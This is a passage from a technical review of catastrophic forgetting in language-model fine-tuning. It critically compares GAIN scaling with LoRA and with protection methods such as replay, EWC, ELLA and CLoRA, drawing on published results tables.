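where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest factors. In the example, the singular values rise from 3 and 1 to about 4.84 and 1.24. These are increases of 61% and 24%, within the range that factors of 1 and 2 allow. The same limit applies to WS.

The limit loosens as the factors move away from 1. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with GAIN-FFN on the eight domains three times, for 24 stages. The share of factors within 5% of 1 fell from 73% after the first stage to 21% after the last, when the factors ranged from 0.43 to 1.57. No factor came close to zero, so scaling preserved the column space, but by then it could have changed some singular values by more than half.

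All of these results concern one matrix at a time. Yao and colleagues argue that the guarantee "composes through depth" because it holds in every layer, but their proof covers only single layers. Scaling one layer changes the inputs to the next, and because the network is nonlinear, this can activate units that were inactive before. For example, if a later unit outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, an input of 0.9 produces 0, but multiplying that input by 1.2 gives 1.08, and the unit outputs 0.08. Later layers can therefore behave in new ways even though no layer has left its original output space.

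### Weight changes after eight domains

Yao and colleagues measured how far each method had turned the leading directions of W_O in five of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers. They compared the top ten output directions before training, v₁ to v₁₀, with the top ten after eight domains, v′₁ to v′₁₀:

Overlap = (1/10) Σ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)², summing over all pairs of i and j

An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space. Two random sets of ten directions in 1,280 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.008. Relative weight change is the size of the total change to the matrix divided by the size of the original matrix, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. LoRA and DoRA have rank 8. The sequence of domains starts with Wikipedia.

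| Method | Overlap of top ten directions | Relative weight change | Final change on earlier domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | 0.91 | 0.10 | −13.4% |
| GAIN | 0.88 | 0.14 | −9.8% |
| LoRA | 0.53 | 0.24 | +11.7% |
| DoRA | 0.56 | 0.23 | +14.2% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that nearly half of LoRA's leading directions are intruders, and that the turning explains the forgetting. The overlap does not support the first claim, because it compares the top ten directions only with the previous top ten. If training moves a pretrained direction from fifteenth place to fifth, the overlap falls even though the direction is not new. Shuttleworth and colleagues' test for intruders avoids this problem by comparing each leading direction with all the pretrained ones.

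The size of the weight change, shown in the next column of the table, could also explain the result behind the second claim. The methods that turned the leading directions most also changed the weights most, so four averages cannot show which of the two matters. A larger update usually turns directions further, whatever its form. For example, GAIN changed W_O by 0.16 in layer 27, with an overlap of 0.76, and LoRA changed it by 0.18 in layer 35, with an overlap of 0.73.

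But the size of the weight change does not fully explain how far the leading directions turned either. In layer 35, GAIN's change was 0.14, not far below LoRA's, yet its overlap was 0.94. For small updates, the loss of overlap should grow roughly with the square of the weight change. Relative to the square of the change, LoRA turned the leading directions more than GAIN did in three of the five layers and slightly less in the other two.

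There are also two reasons for caution about the weight changes. The figure for GAIN-FFN omits W_down, where that method has four times as many factors as in W_O. Also, Yao and colleagues give a range of 0.94 to 1.06 for GAIN's factors at the same learning rate. Factors in that range cannot change a matrix by more than 6%, but GAIN's change is 0.14, so the range probably comes from an earlier point in training or from another run.

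### A smaller change as a rival explanation

The distance the weights move is not enough alone to explain why GAIN forgets less than LoRA. In the curvature account of forgetting, damage grows with the square of that distance. LoRA moved W_O 1.7 times as far as GAIN, so it would do about three times as much damage if the curvature were equal. The actual gap was far larger. Over eight domains, LoRA lost dozens of percentage points of its gains and GAIN lost less than one.

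A better measure of an update's size is how much it changes a layer's output on old text, calculated as the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over old inputs. Two updates that change the weights by the same amount can differ greatly on this measure if old inputs activate one more than the other. Yao and colleagues have not published this measurement for GAIN and LoRA.

Their own learning-rate experiments show that keeping the column space does not prevent forgetting. The table gives the range of GAIN-FFN's factors on GPT-2 Large after eight domains.

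| Learning rate | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Factors within 5% of 1 | Final change on earlier domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 1.77 | 36.8% | −12.9% |
| 0.003 | −0.51 | 2.28 | 19.3% | −6.7% |
| 0.01 | −1.33 | 3.11 | 10.4% | +13.5% |

Scaling preserves the column space in all three runs unless a factor is exactly zero, which is very unlikely. Yet as the factors moved further from 1, the model went from better than pretrained on earlier domains to worse. Yao and colleagues call this decline instability rather than forgetting, because negative factors reverse features that later layers rely on. But the model learned each new domain at that learning rate, with an average in-domain change of −22.5%, and ended up worse at the earlier ones, which is forgetting by the usual measures and happened without any new output directions.

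Conversely, LoRA left earlier domains slightly better than pretrained, on average, in the nineteen-domain sequence.

Yao and colleagues see further support for their account in an experiment that trained GPT-2 Large on English Wikipedia and then on German Wikipedia. After the English stage alone, German perplexity had risen by 18.1% under rank-8 LoRA and 0.4% under GAIN-FFN. They interpret this as LoRA leaking into parts of the model that did not need to change. However, LoRA also lowered English perplexity more, by 32.9% compared with 21.0%, so its update may simply have been larger.

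Stronger evidence on size comes from experiments that edit a finished LoRA update. Huang and colleagues multiplied the whole update by a number between 0 and 1. Shrinking it often recovered general ability while keeping much of the gain on the new task, even though this changes no direction. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, instead changed the strength of each direction separately. They took 18 rank-16 adapters for two models with eight billion weights, trained on code, mathematics or instructions, and wrote each update as

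BA = U diag(σ) Vᵀ

Making the strengths in σ more equal, then rescaling them to keep their sum the same, raised the average score on the adapters' own tasks from 68.0% to 72.1%. It also cut the average shortfall against the original model on other abilities from 2.71 points to 0.34. The directions in U and V did not change. The same directions can therefore cause noticeable forgetting or almost none, depending on their strengths. PARA, an earlier method that deletes an adapter's weakest directions, reduced the shortfall only to 2.37 points at best.

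Evening out the strengths also shrinks the update. Strengths of 3 and 1 have a combined size of √(9 + 1), or 3.16, while strengths of 2 and 2 have the same sum but a size of only 2.83. Tian and colleagues therefore tested simpler edits that matched their method's average squared effect on each layer's output. These edits recovered much of the benefit, which suggests that size accounts for a large part of the improvement. However, they measured the effect on text from the new task, so the simpler edits and the original method may still have differed in how much they disturbed the model's handling of other text.

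The unedited adapters had improved their target scores by only 1.5 points over the original models, probably because training had made their updates too large. Shrinking an update that is too large can improve both learning and retention, but shrinking may help a well-tuned adapter less.

Larger weight changes also accompany more forgetting in full fine-tuning. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Llama 2 7B learned less mathematics and forgot more with the Muon optimizer than with Adam. The weights moved further from their pretrained values when the mismatch between the fine-tuning and pretraining optimizers was more severe.

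But Huang and colleagues argue that the amount of movement alone doesn't fully explain forgetting. They compared hidden states on general questions before and after fine-tuning, rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference. Because a rotation preserves the relations between examples, this difference reflects how much those relations changed. It had a correlation of 0.71 with forgetting across 20 fine-tuned models and eight places in the network. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates weights, moved the hidden states but distorted the relations less than LoRA did. The kind of change therefore seems to matter as well as the amount, though here "kind" refers to the relations between examples, not to whether an output lies in the pretrained column space.

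An experiment could separate the effect of an update's size from that of its direction by training LoRA on the same eight domains while limiting the size of its updates. After each step, the researchers would shrink the update in every layer until its average squared effect on general text was no greater than GAIN's. If the limited LoRA learned as much as GAIN and forgot as little, size would explain the difference. If it still forgot more, direction would matter too.

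Yao and colleagues could run an easier test with data they already have. On Mistral-7B, they moved the weights gradually from their pretrained values to their adapted ones. LAMBADA perplexity stayed between 13.90 and 13.92 under GAIN but rose from 13.90 to 16.21 under LoRA. They describe GAIN as moving along a flat valley and LoRA as crossing a ridge. But by the halfway point, LoRA may have changed the model much more than GAIN has. Plotting perplexity against the change in the layers' outputs for both methods would show whether GAIN's path is flatter or just shorter.

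### Why gains survive later domains

Low forgetting in a sequence also requires that training on one domain preserve the adjustments for earlier domains. Yao and colleagues explain this through the gradient term, arguing that each domain changes the scaling factors only slightly and in ways nearly unrelated to another domain's gradient, so the effects on that domain's loss cancel. To check this, they trained GAIN-FFN separately on five domains and found correlations of only 0.00 to 0.14 between the domains' scaling factors.

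The same argument applies to LoRA's parameters, so it does not explain why scaling forgets less. On Mistral-7B, the updates for Wikipedia and medical text had a cosine similarity of 0.002 under GAIN and 0.033 under LoRA. LoRA's similarity is higher, but both pairs of updates are almost at right angles. The argument also omits the curvature term.

Yao and colleagues propose that the model ends up better on earlier domains than it was after pretraining because the domains share a useful correction. They report that 20% to 40% of the variance in the scaling factors is common to all five domains, and this shared part strengthens and weakens the same features in each. They hypothesize that pretraining left some features too strong or too weak for ordinary text, and that training on any domain partly fixes this.

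Yao and colleagues tested the idea by splitting each domain's update into a shared part and a domain-specific part. Removing the shared part halved the improvement on earlier domains, and keeping only the shared part retained 81% of the improvement. They call the shared part necessary and largely sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong because half the improvement remained without it.

The size of the shared part is also hard to reconcile with the low correlations. If 20% to 40% of the variance were common to all five domains, the correlations between them should be about 0.2 to 0.4. If the shared part is the average of the five sets of factors, some apparent sharing would arise by chance. The average of five unrelated sets with equal variance has a fifth of each set's variance, and correlations of 0.14 would raise this to 31%. Removing such an average would also remove some domain-specific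 learning, because it contains a fifth of each domain's own adjustment.

A general correction should also help domains the model has not yet trained on, but there is little sign of this. With two million tokens per domain, GAIN-FFN had lowered perplexity on the next domain by an average of only 0.5% just before training on it. Perplexity fell by 9.1% on LAMBADA but rose by 6.4% on HellaSwag. Most of the benefit on earlier domains therefore probably came from their own training. Computing the shared part from four domains and applying it to the fifth would test the hypothesis more directly, because the fifth domain's own adjustments could not contribute.

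## Protecting earlier domains while training LoRA

The loss for training a LoRA adapter on a new domain covers only the new text, so it does not penalise changes that harm earlier domains. GAIN and (IA)³ limit the harm by restricting the form of the update. A developer can instead keep LoRA and protect earlier domains by mixing in old text (replay), penalising changes to important parameters, steering new updates away from old ones, or giving each domain its own adapter. Most of these methods need something extra, such as stored text, a record of which parameters matter, or a way to recognise each domain. Replay is the simplest. In Yao and colleagues' own tests, LoRA with replay learned more than GAIN-FFN and finished with performance at least as good on earlier domains.

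### Replay

In replay, the developer saves a small sample of text from each domain and uses it in some of the later training steps. Those steps follow the gradient of the loss on the old domains, so they undo part of the forgetting caused by the steps on the new domain.

Yao and colleagues saved 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each domain, about 8% of its training text, and used them in every fourth training step. The table compares this with other protection methods on GPT-2 Large, over the eight-domain sequence that starts with Wikipedia. The LoRA runs adapted W_O at rank 8, except for the stacked adapters. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalizes changes to important parameters, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

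| Method | In-domain change | Final change on earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| LoRA with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| LoRA with EWC, λ = 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| LoRA with EWC, λ = 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| LoRA with EWC, λ = 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| Stacked rank-1 adapters | not reported | +4.1% |
| GAIN-FFN | −17.3% | −13.4% |
| GAIN-FFN with replay | −16.1% | −15.1% |

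LoRA with replay did better than GAIN-FFN on both measures. It improved in-domain perplexity by 5.1 points more, but its 0.3-point lead in the final change is within the variation between random seeds, so Yao and colleagues' description of the two as "essentially tied" is fair for that measure. LoRA with replay still forgot more than GAIN-FFN, but its larger initial gain made up for this. The gap between the two columns, a rough measure of lost gain, is about 9 points for LoRA with replay, 4 for GAIN-FFN and 36 for plain LoRA.

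Yao and colleagues reply that replay, unlike GAIN, requires the developer to keep past training text and to know when one domain ends and the next begins. The need for old text is a serious obstacle when privacy rules or licences forbid keeping it, but storage space is not a problem, since all 128 saved sequences take up about one megabyte. The point about boundaries is weaker, because a developer who trains on one corpus after another usually knows when each begins. A developer who doesn't know could keep a random sample of everything the model has trained on.

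Replay protects only the kinds of text that are replayed. In *ELLA*, Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on four text-classification tasks in turn and tested it on five general benchmarks. Average accuracy on these benchmarks fell by 2.2 points with plain LoRA and by 3.4 points with LoRA that replayed 2% of the earlier tasks' data. The replayed data included nothing meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

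Replay's performance also depends heavily on how researchers set it up. Das Biswas and colleagues report a final average accuracy of 73.6% for LoRA with replay on a sequence of 15 classification tasks, using T5-Large (770 million weights). *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports only 54.2% for replay with the same model on a similar benchmark. A new method that outperforms replay may therefore have been compared only with a weak version of it.

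Some methods combine replay with averaging. In *Analyzing and Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Parameter Efficient Tuning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the adapters from before and after training on a new task, and found that some mixtures of the two had better average accuracy over old and new tasks than either one. Their method, I-LoRA, therefore keeps two adapters. The fast adapter trains on new and stored examples, and the slow one moves a small fraction of the way towards it after each step. A penalty keeps the fast adapter's internal representations of stored examples close to the slow one's.

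### Replay without stored text

A language model learns to imitate its training text, so it can generate its own replay data. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before training on new text and let it write freely, starting from only a marker that opens a document. During the new training, they add a penalty to the loss:

Loss = L_new + λD

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the new model's predictions on the generated text. Training the model to predict the generated tokens instead would, on average, change the weights in the same direction, but the divergence has a less noisy gradient because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token.

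They tested this on a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on general web text and fine-tuned on mathematical web pages. The penalty reduced forgetting the most, and it worked as well with generated text as with real pretraining text. LoRA without replay learned less and forgot more than ordinary full fine-tuning in this test. However, all the runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, which was probably too low for LoRA.

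Replay also makes higher learning rates usable, so training needs far fewer steps than it would at a low rate. When Marek and colleagues mixed replayed English into the training of small models on Spanish, a high rate reached the same Spanish loss as a low one much sooner and caused little forgetting. Replay adds some computation to each step, but the saving in steps can outweigh it.

In their largest test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not published the model's pretraining data, so they used either generated text or public data from another model, OLMo 3. With both kinds of text, the divergence penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Training the model directly to predict the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no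 replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this forced the model to learn another new kind of text, whereas the divergence penalty only discourages changes in its predictions.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and only one new body of text, and the replay runs trained all the weights rather than a LoRA adapter. The only longer sequence had four simple tasks on strings of digits, such as sorting and addition. Replay prevented any forgetting there, but a sequence of natural domains would be harder. Luo and colleagues found that a model soon stops generating kinds of text that fine-tuning leaves out, so a copy frozen after several domains might write almost nothing from the first one unless replay had preserved that ability.

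### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC replaces old text with a record of which parameters mattered for it. After training on a domain, the developer runs a sample of its text through the model and computes the gradient for each trained parameter. The average squared gradient, F, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to that parameter. Training on the next domain then minimises

Loss = L_new + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

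where θᵢ is the current value of parameter i and θᵢ,old is its value at the end of the earlier domain. If λ is 10, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss when F is 5, but only 0.005 when F is 0.05. Training can therefore change unimportant parameters freely and will change important ones only if the new domain benefits a lot.

This penalty uses the curvature formula for forgetting but treats each parameter separately. It therefore takes little compute, but it misses parameter changes that do little harm individually and much more in combination.

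In the GPT-2 Large tests, Yao and colleagues estimated F from 64 sequences per domain. Raising λ steadily improved the final change on earlier domains and reduced learning. GAIN-FFN did better than EWC on both measures only at λ = 100,000, although Yao and colleagues write that it "dominates EWC" on the learning-forgetting frontier. At λ = 10,000, LoRA with EWC learned 4.2 points more than GAIN-FFN but ended 8.1 points worse on earlier domains, so the choice depends on whether a developer values learning or retention more. LoRA with replay beat EWC on both measures at both values of λ.

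EWC must store F and the old value of each trained parameter. For a rank-8 adapter on W_O, that is about 1.5 million numbers, or 6 megabytes at four bytes each, which is several times the size of the replay store. The advantage of EWC is that the developer does not have to keep any text.

Applying EWC to all of a model's weights takes much more time and storage. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, report that for GPT-J, which has six billion weights, it takes 22 hours on one data-centre GPU and 23 gigabytes of storage. Their alternative first trains the model on general text and records how much each weight's movement contributed to lowering the loss. They report that this is about 20 times faster and needs 10% to 15% of the storage, though it adds a round of training before the developer can start on the new domain.

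LaLoRA avoids most of the overhead by measuring importance only for the adapter's parameters. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues designed it to protect a pretrained model's general abilities (*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, 2025), so the penalty pulls the adapter towards its starting values, which leave the model unchanged. Before fine-tuning, they ran one small batch from each of three general benchmarks through the model and used the squared gradients as the importance values F. A's gradient is zero at the starting values, so by their formulas the penalty restrains only B.

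The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics with rank-16 adapters and averaged the results over three random seeds. General accuracy is the average on the same three benchmarks. The "equal penalty" treats every parameter as equally important.

| Method | General accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
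| LaLoRA, set for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty, set for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty, set for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

(The text of the paper gives 65.9% for LaLoRA's best general accuracy, but the table has 64.9%.)

LaLoRA retained four more points of general accuracy than plain LoRA, with almost no loss in mathematics. Its estimates of parameter importance mattered mainly when the researchers chose penalty settings that favored retention. With those settings, penalizing changes to all parameters equally lowered the mathematics score by 6.4 points. With settings that favored learning, the equal penalty did almost as well as LaLoRA. Estimates that also included interactions between parameters did no better.

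Measuring importance and forgetting on the same benchmarks favours LaLoRA. But when Sliwa and colleagues measured importance on only one benchmark, either pronoun questions or school science, the penalty still reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks. They suggest that developers publish importance estimates with their models, so that users can protect general abilities without the pretraining data. The experiments covered only one round of fine-tuning, so they do not show how well the penalty works when a model is fine-tuned on many domains in turn.

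### Keeping new updates away from old ones

Another approach restricts the directions a new adapter can use. O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task, keeps the earlier ones, and penalises overlap between the new adapter's directions and theirs. InfLoRA fixes the matrix A before training so that inputs from earlier tasks barely activate it.

A new adapter can still respond to old-domain inputs even when it is at right angles to the old adapter. Suppose the first adapter responds to the input direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second to (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, but an old-domain input of (2, 1) still activates the second adapter with a strength of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. O-LoRA therefore protects an old domain fully only if the old adapter's directions cover everything that matters in that domain's inputs.

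Das Biswas and colleagues object that strict separation also prevents tasks from sharing useful directions, and that the available directions run out as tasks accumulate. Running out seems unlikely in their own experiments, since 15 rank-8 adapters occupy at most 120 of T5-Large's 1,024 dimensions.

Their method, ELLA, adds up all the earlier updates to a weight matrix in W_past and penalises the new update ΔW according to how much each individual weight has already changed:

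Penalty = λ Σ (ΔWᵢⱼ × W_past,ᵢⱼ)²

If earlier tasks changed one weight by 0.2 and another by 0.01, the same new change is penalized 400 times as much on the first. The formula is EWC with the squared past change in place of F, though Das Biswas and colleagues describe it as keeping subspaces apart. It needs no old text and no extra gradients. W_past is zero before the first task, so nothing is protected during the first update.

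The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of each sequence. The generative tasks include code, mathematics and questions in several languages.

| Method | T5-Large, 15 classification tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, 15 classification tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.2% | 65.9% | 28.2% |
| O-LoRA | 65.3% | 66.8% | 28.5% |
| LoRA with 2% replay | 73.6% | 73.5% | 33.0% |
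| ELLA | 73.6% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Plain LoRA's performance collapsed on T5-Large, so every kind of protection looked impressive by comparison. The larger model forgot much less without protection, and O-LoRA barely improved on plain LoRA for that model. ELLA's results were close to replay's in all three columns. ELLA also raised average accuracy on the five general benchmarks by 1.1 points after the four-task sequence, while replay lowered it. This makes ELLA a strong option when a developer cannot keep old text, at least for tasks like these.

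ELLA's claimed saving in storage is doubtful. Das Biswas and colleagues report that it needs 4.19 megabytes, compared with 31.46 for O-LoRA. But a single 1,024-by-1,024 matrix takes 4.19 megabytes at four bytes per number, and T5-Large has dozens of adapted matrices of that size. The ELLA figure therefore seems to cover only one of them.

CLoRA restricts the directions of an update without using any information about earlier domains. Lu and colleagues choose k random directions for each side of the adapter before training and penalise the adapter for using them. With k = 2,048, the penalty covers half of the 4,096 input directions of a Llama 2 7B attention matrix. They fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions and measured forgetting on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They also measured how much the update changed each layer's output on ordinary text, relative to the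 input's size.

| Method | Commonsense accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 34.9% | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 79.9% | 26.7% | 0.79 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.8% | 26.9% | 0.95 |
| LoRA, equal penalty | 80.8% | 32.9% | 0.29 |
| CLoRA, k = 2,048 | 83.7% | 38.7% | 0.14 |

CLoRA both learned and retained the most, likely because it kept the update small. Its forbidden directions were random, so it could not have succeeded by finding the ones that mattered to the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting was lowest where the output changed least, which supports the view that the size of the change matters more than whether its directions are new. Lowering the rank from 32 to 8 shrank the update's strongest direction by more than two-thirds, but the output changed more and forgetting stayed the same.

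CLoRA may outperform LoRA partly because the LoRA run had changed the weights too much, since restricting the changes also improved learning. When Lu and colleagues trained on mathematics, plain LoRA reached 60.6% accuracy on school problems. CLoRA's accuracy peaked at 64.6% with 128 forbidden directions (k = 128) and fell to 63.5% with k = 256. The best number of forbidden directions therefore depends on how much the model has to learn.

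A developer can also restrict which layers change. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Owodunni and Kumar, 2025) builds on evidence that multilingual models process text in its original language in the early layers, mostly in English in the middle layers, and in the original language again in the final layers. The paper's method, LayRA, applies LoRA to the first ten and last two layers and freezes the layers between them. It also fully trains the token embeddings and the output layer, which together have about a billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

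They trained this model on about 1.2 billion tokens of Galician, Swahili or Urdu. LayRA forgot considerably less of the original languages than LoRA applied to every layer, and learned the new ones about as well. It improved on the other methods by more than a point on average in 12 of 19 groups of experiments. They could not use replay because Meta has not released the pretraining data, and replay would also become expensive for models with over a hundred languages. LayRA needs no old text, but it relies on knowing which layers handle the new material. Medical and legal English may not divide between layers in this way.

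### A separate adapter for each domain

Loading only the adapter that matches the text avoids interference between domains, and adapters are small enough that storage is rarely a problem. Yao and colleagues' stacked adapters all stay active, so they are not a test of this approach.

Separation also prevents domains from helping one another. Lu and colleagues compared a separate T5-Large model for each task with one model trained on all the tasks together. On the four-task benchmark, the separate models averaged 70.0% and the joint model 80.0%. CLoRA, which trained on the tasks in turn, reached 79.0%, so complete isolation lowered accuracy far more than forgetting did. On a more varied set of 15 tasks, the separate models did best at 78.1%, compared with 76.5% for joint training and 70.8% for CLoRA.

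The main difficulty is choosing the adapter when the text has no domain label. One rule is to run the opening of a document through the model with each adapter and keep the adapter that gives the lowest loss. This takes one pass per adapter and gives no clear answer for mixed text, such as a court judgment about a surgical error, where both the legal and the medical adapter would be useful.

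## Comparing methods at equal learning

In their main comparisons, Yao and colleagues trained LoRA and GAIN at the same learning rate, 0.001. As with LoRA and full fine-tuning, methods trained at the same rate may not learn the same amount. For GPT-2 Large, they also published results at enough other settings to compare runs that learned about the same amount, and GAIN-FFN still forgot much less than unprotected LoRA. They published no such comparison for the four larger models in their headline result.

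### Why one learning rate is not an equal test

The same learning rate can change the weights by different amounts, because the methods train different parameters. Suppose a step at learning rate 0.001 moves every trained parameter by 0.001, roughly as Adam does. Full fine-tuning then changes a weight of 0.05 by 0.001, or 2%. GAIN moves the factor that multiplies the weight from 1 to 1.001, which changes the weight by 0.1%. Rank-1 LoRA moves an entry of B by 0.001, and the weight changes by that amount times an entry of A. If the entry of A is 0.2, the weight changes by 0.0002, or 0.4%.

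Even close variants of LoRA need different learning rates. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then searched for the best rate for plain LoRA and nine variants. On a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other, but the rates that produced them differed by a factor of up to 18.

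Comparing methods at a single learning rate can be misleading. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts A and B from the strongest parts of W, beat LoRA by 4.6 points at a learning rate of 0.00002 and lost by 3.8 points at 0.002. At their best rates, the two scored 20.7% and 20.5%. Lee and colleagues attribute such differences to the curvature of the loss, because a step overshoots when the learning rate is too large for the sharpest curvature. On the Qwen3 model, PiSSA's largest curvature was initially about ten times LoRA's, and it needed about a tenth of the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most variants once its learning rate was high enough.

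Those two studies measured learning but not forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) measured both for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of general ability. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings by new-task accuracy alone raised that accuracy by 2.2 points but lost an additional 7.1 points of general ability.

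They suggest choosing settings either by maximising the sum of the new-task gain and the change in general ability, or by fixing an acceptable amount of forgetting and finding the largest gain within it. Both methods require testing general ability directly, because the distance the weights had moved did not distinguish runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

Methods still differ after tuning. On bar exam questions, with at most 3 points of forgetting allowed, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points. A method that trains the model on its own answers, guided by a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer, gained 18.5. Joshi and colleagues did not test low-rank methods, but Liu and colleagues had already found that using only one learning rate per method can change the conclusions about LoRA.

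### LoRA's rate on the larger models

Yao and colleagues trained three larger models on medical abstracts alone. With LoRA, a learning rate of 0.001 was so high that even the models' perplexity on medical text got worse. The table compares LoRA at both learning rates with GAIN and includes the percentage change in perplexity on LAMBADA, which the models had not been trained on.

| Model | GAIN, medical | GAIN, LAMBADA | LoRA at 0.001, medical | LoRA at 0.001, LAMBADA | LoRA at 0.0003, medical | LoRA at 0.0003, LAMBADA |
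|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −3.1 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +2.7 | −3.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | −2.4 | −0.3 | +1.4 | −0.2 | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | −1.3 | −0.1 | +8.3 | +0.5 | −4.1 | −0.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.0003, LoRA learned more than GAIN on all three models without reducing performance on LAMBADA. Yao and colleagues nevertheless write that damage to other domains "remains" at this lower rate. The only sign of that damage is a small drop, at most 0.7 points, on some general benchmarks.

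Much of their other evidence on large models also comes from LoRA runs with learning rates that were too high. When they trained Llama-2-70B on books, LoRA at 0.001 raised perplexity by 17.5% on the books and 20.9% on LAMBADA. They call this catastrophic damage to another domain, but the model also got worse on the books it was trained on. Another test, meant to make the methods equally aggressive, used 0.01 for GAIN and 0.003 for LoRA. GAIN lowered Wikipedia perplexity by 16% to 26% with almost no effect on LAMBADA, while LoRA more than tripled Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia. These results are good evidence that GAIN tolerates a wide range of learning rates, which saves developers some tuning, but they are of little help in judging how much a well-tuned LoRA forgets.

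The best learning rate for LoRA also depends on the task. At 0.001, Mistral-7B's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 51.3% to 28.6%. At 0.0003, it rose to 55.9%, about the same as GAIN's 55.6%. But on classifying the sentiment of financial news, LoRA gained 19.0 points at 0.001 and 10.2 at 0.0003. GAIN gained 12.0.

The headline figures for the four larger models all come from runs at a learning rate of 0.001, so LoRA was badly tuned on at least three of them. (Yao and colleagues did not publish the medical test for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B.) A lower rate would probably shrink the gap, but its true size is unknown because nobody has published results for the eight-domain sequence at 0.0003 on these models. The single medical stage isn't enough to estimate it, because LoRA's damage on GPT-2 Large built up over several stages even at the lower rate.

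### Matched runs on GPT-2 Large

The evidence is much better for GPT-2 Large. The table lists runs in order of how much the model learned. It mixes two domain orders because Yao and colleagues tested replay and EWC with Wikipedia as the first domain.

| Method and setting | First domain | In-domain change | Final change on earlier domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN, 0.0005 | Medical | −14.6% | −12.8% |
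| LoRA rank 1, 0.0003, 1,000 steps | Medical | −17.6% | +7.2% |
| GAIN-FFN, 0.001 | Medical | −17.9% | −12.9% |
| GAIN-FFN, 0.002 | Medical | −20.7% | −10.1% |
| LoRA rank 1, 0.001 | Medical | −21.4% | +17.9% |
| LoRA rank 8 with EWC, λ = 10,000 | Wikipedia | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| GAIN-FFN, 0.003 | Medical | −21.9% | −6.7% |
| LoRA rank 8 with replay | Wikipedia | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| GAIN-FFN, 0.01 | Medical | −22.5% | +13.5% |
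| LoRA rank 2, 0.001 | Medical | −22.6% | +14.5% |

In two pairs of runs with the same domain order, GAIN-FFN and rank-1 LoRA learned almost equally well. GAIN-FFN at a learning rate of 0.003 finished 24.6 points better on earlier domains than LoRA at 0.001, and GAIN-FFN at 0.001 finished 20.1 points better than LoRA at 0.0003. In the main comparison, with both methods at 0.001, the gap was 30.8 points. Unequal learning therefore explains some, but not most, of GAIN-FFN's advantage on this model.

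Scaling causes much less forgetting than LoRA at most levels of learning, but this advantage disappears at the highest level. There, GAIN-FFN at a learning rate of 0.01 and rank-2 LoRA at 0.001 have almost the same in-domain change and damage to earlier domains. Raising GAIN-FFN's rate from 0.001 to 0.003 added 4.0 points of learning and worsened the final change by 6.2. Raising it again to 0.01 added only 0.6 points and worsened the final change by another 20.2.

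Yao and colleagues also stress that LoRA at 0.0003 needed 1,000 steps to learn what GAIN-FFN learned in 200. That claim is shaky because their full table lists an in-domain change of −17.5% for LoRA at 0.0003, with no mention of extra steps. Either the longer run added almost no learning, or the table's figure also comes from a longer run.

This comparison also includes five learning rates for GAIN-FFN but only two for rank-1 LoRA, so it is more likely to have missed LoRA's best trade-off. A finer search over learning rates might find a better LoRA run, though a lower rate does not always help. When Wikipedia came first in the training sequence, rank-8 LoRA learned less at a rate of 0.0003 than at 0.001, and its performance on earlier domains dropped slightly more.

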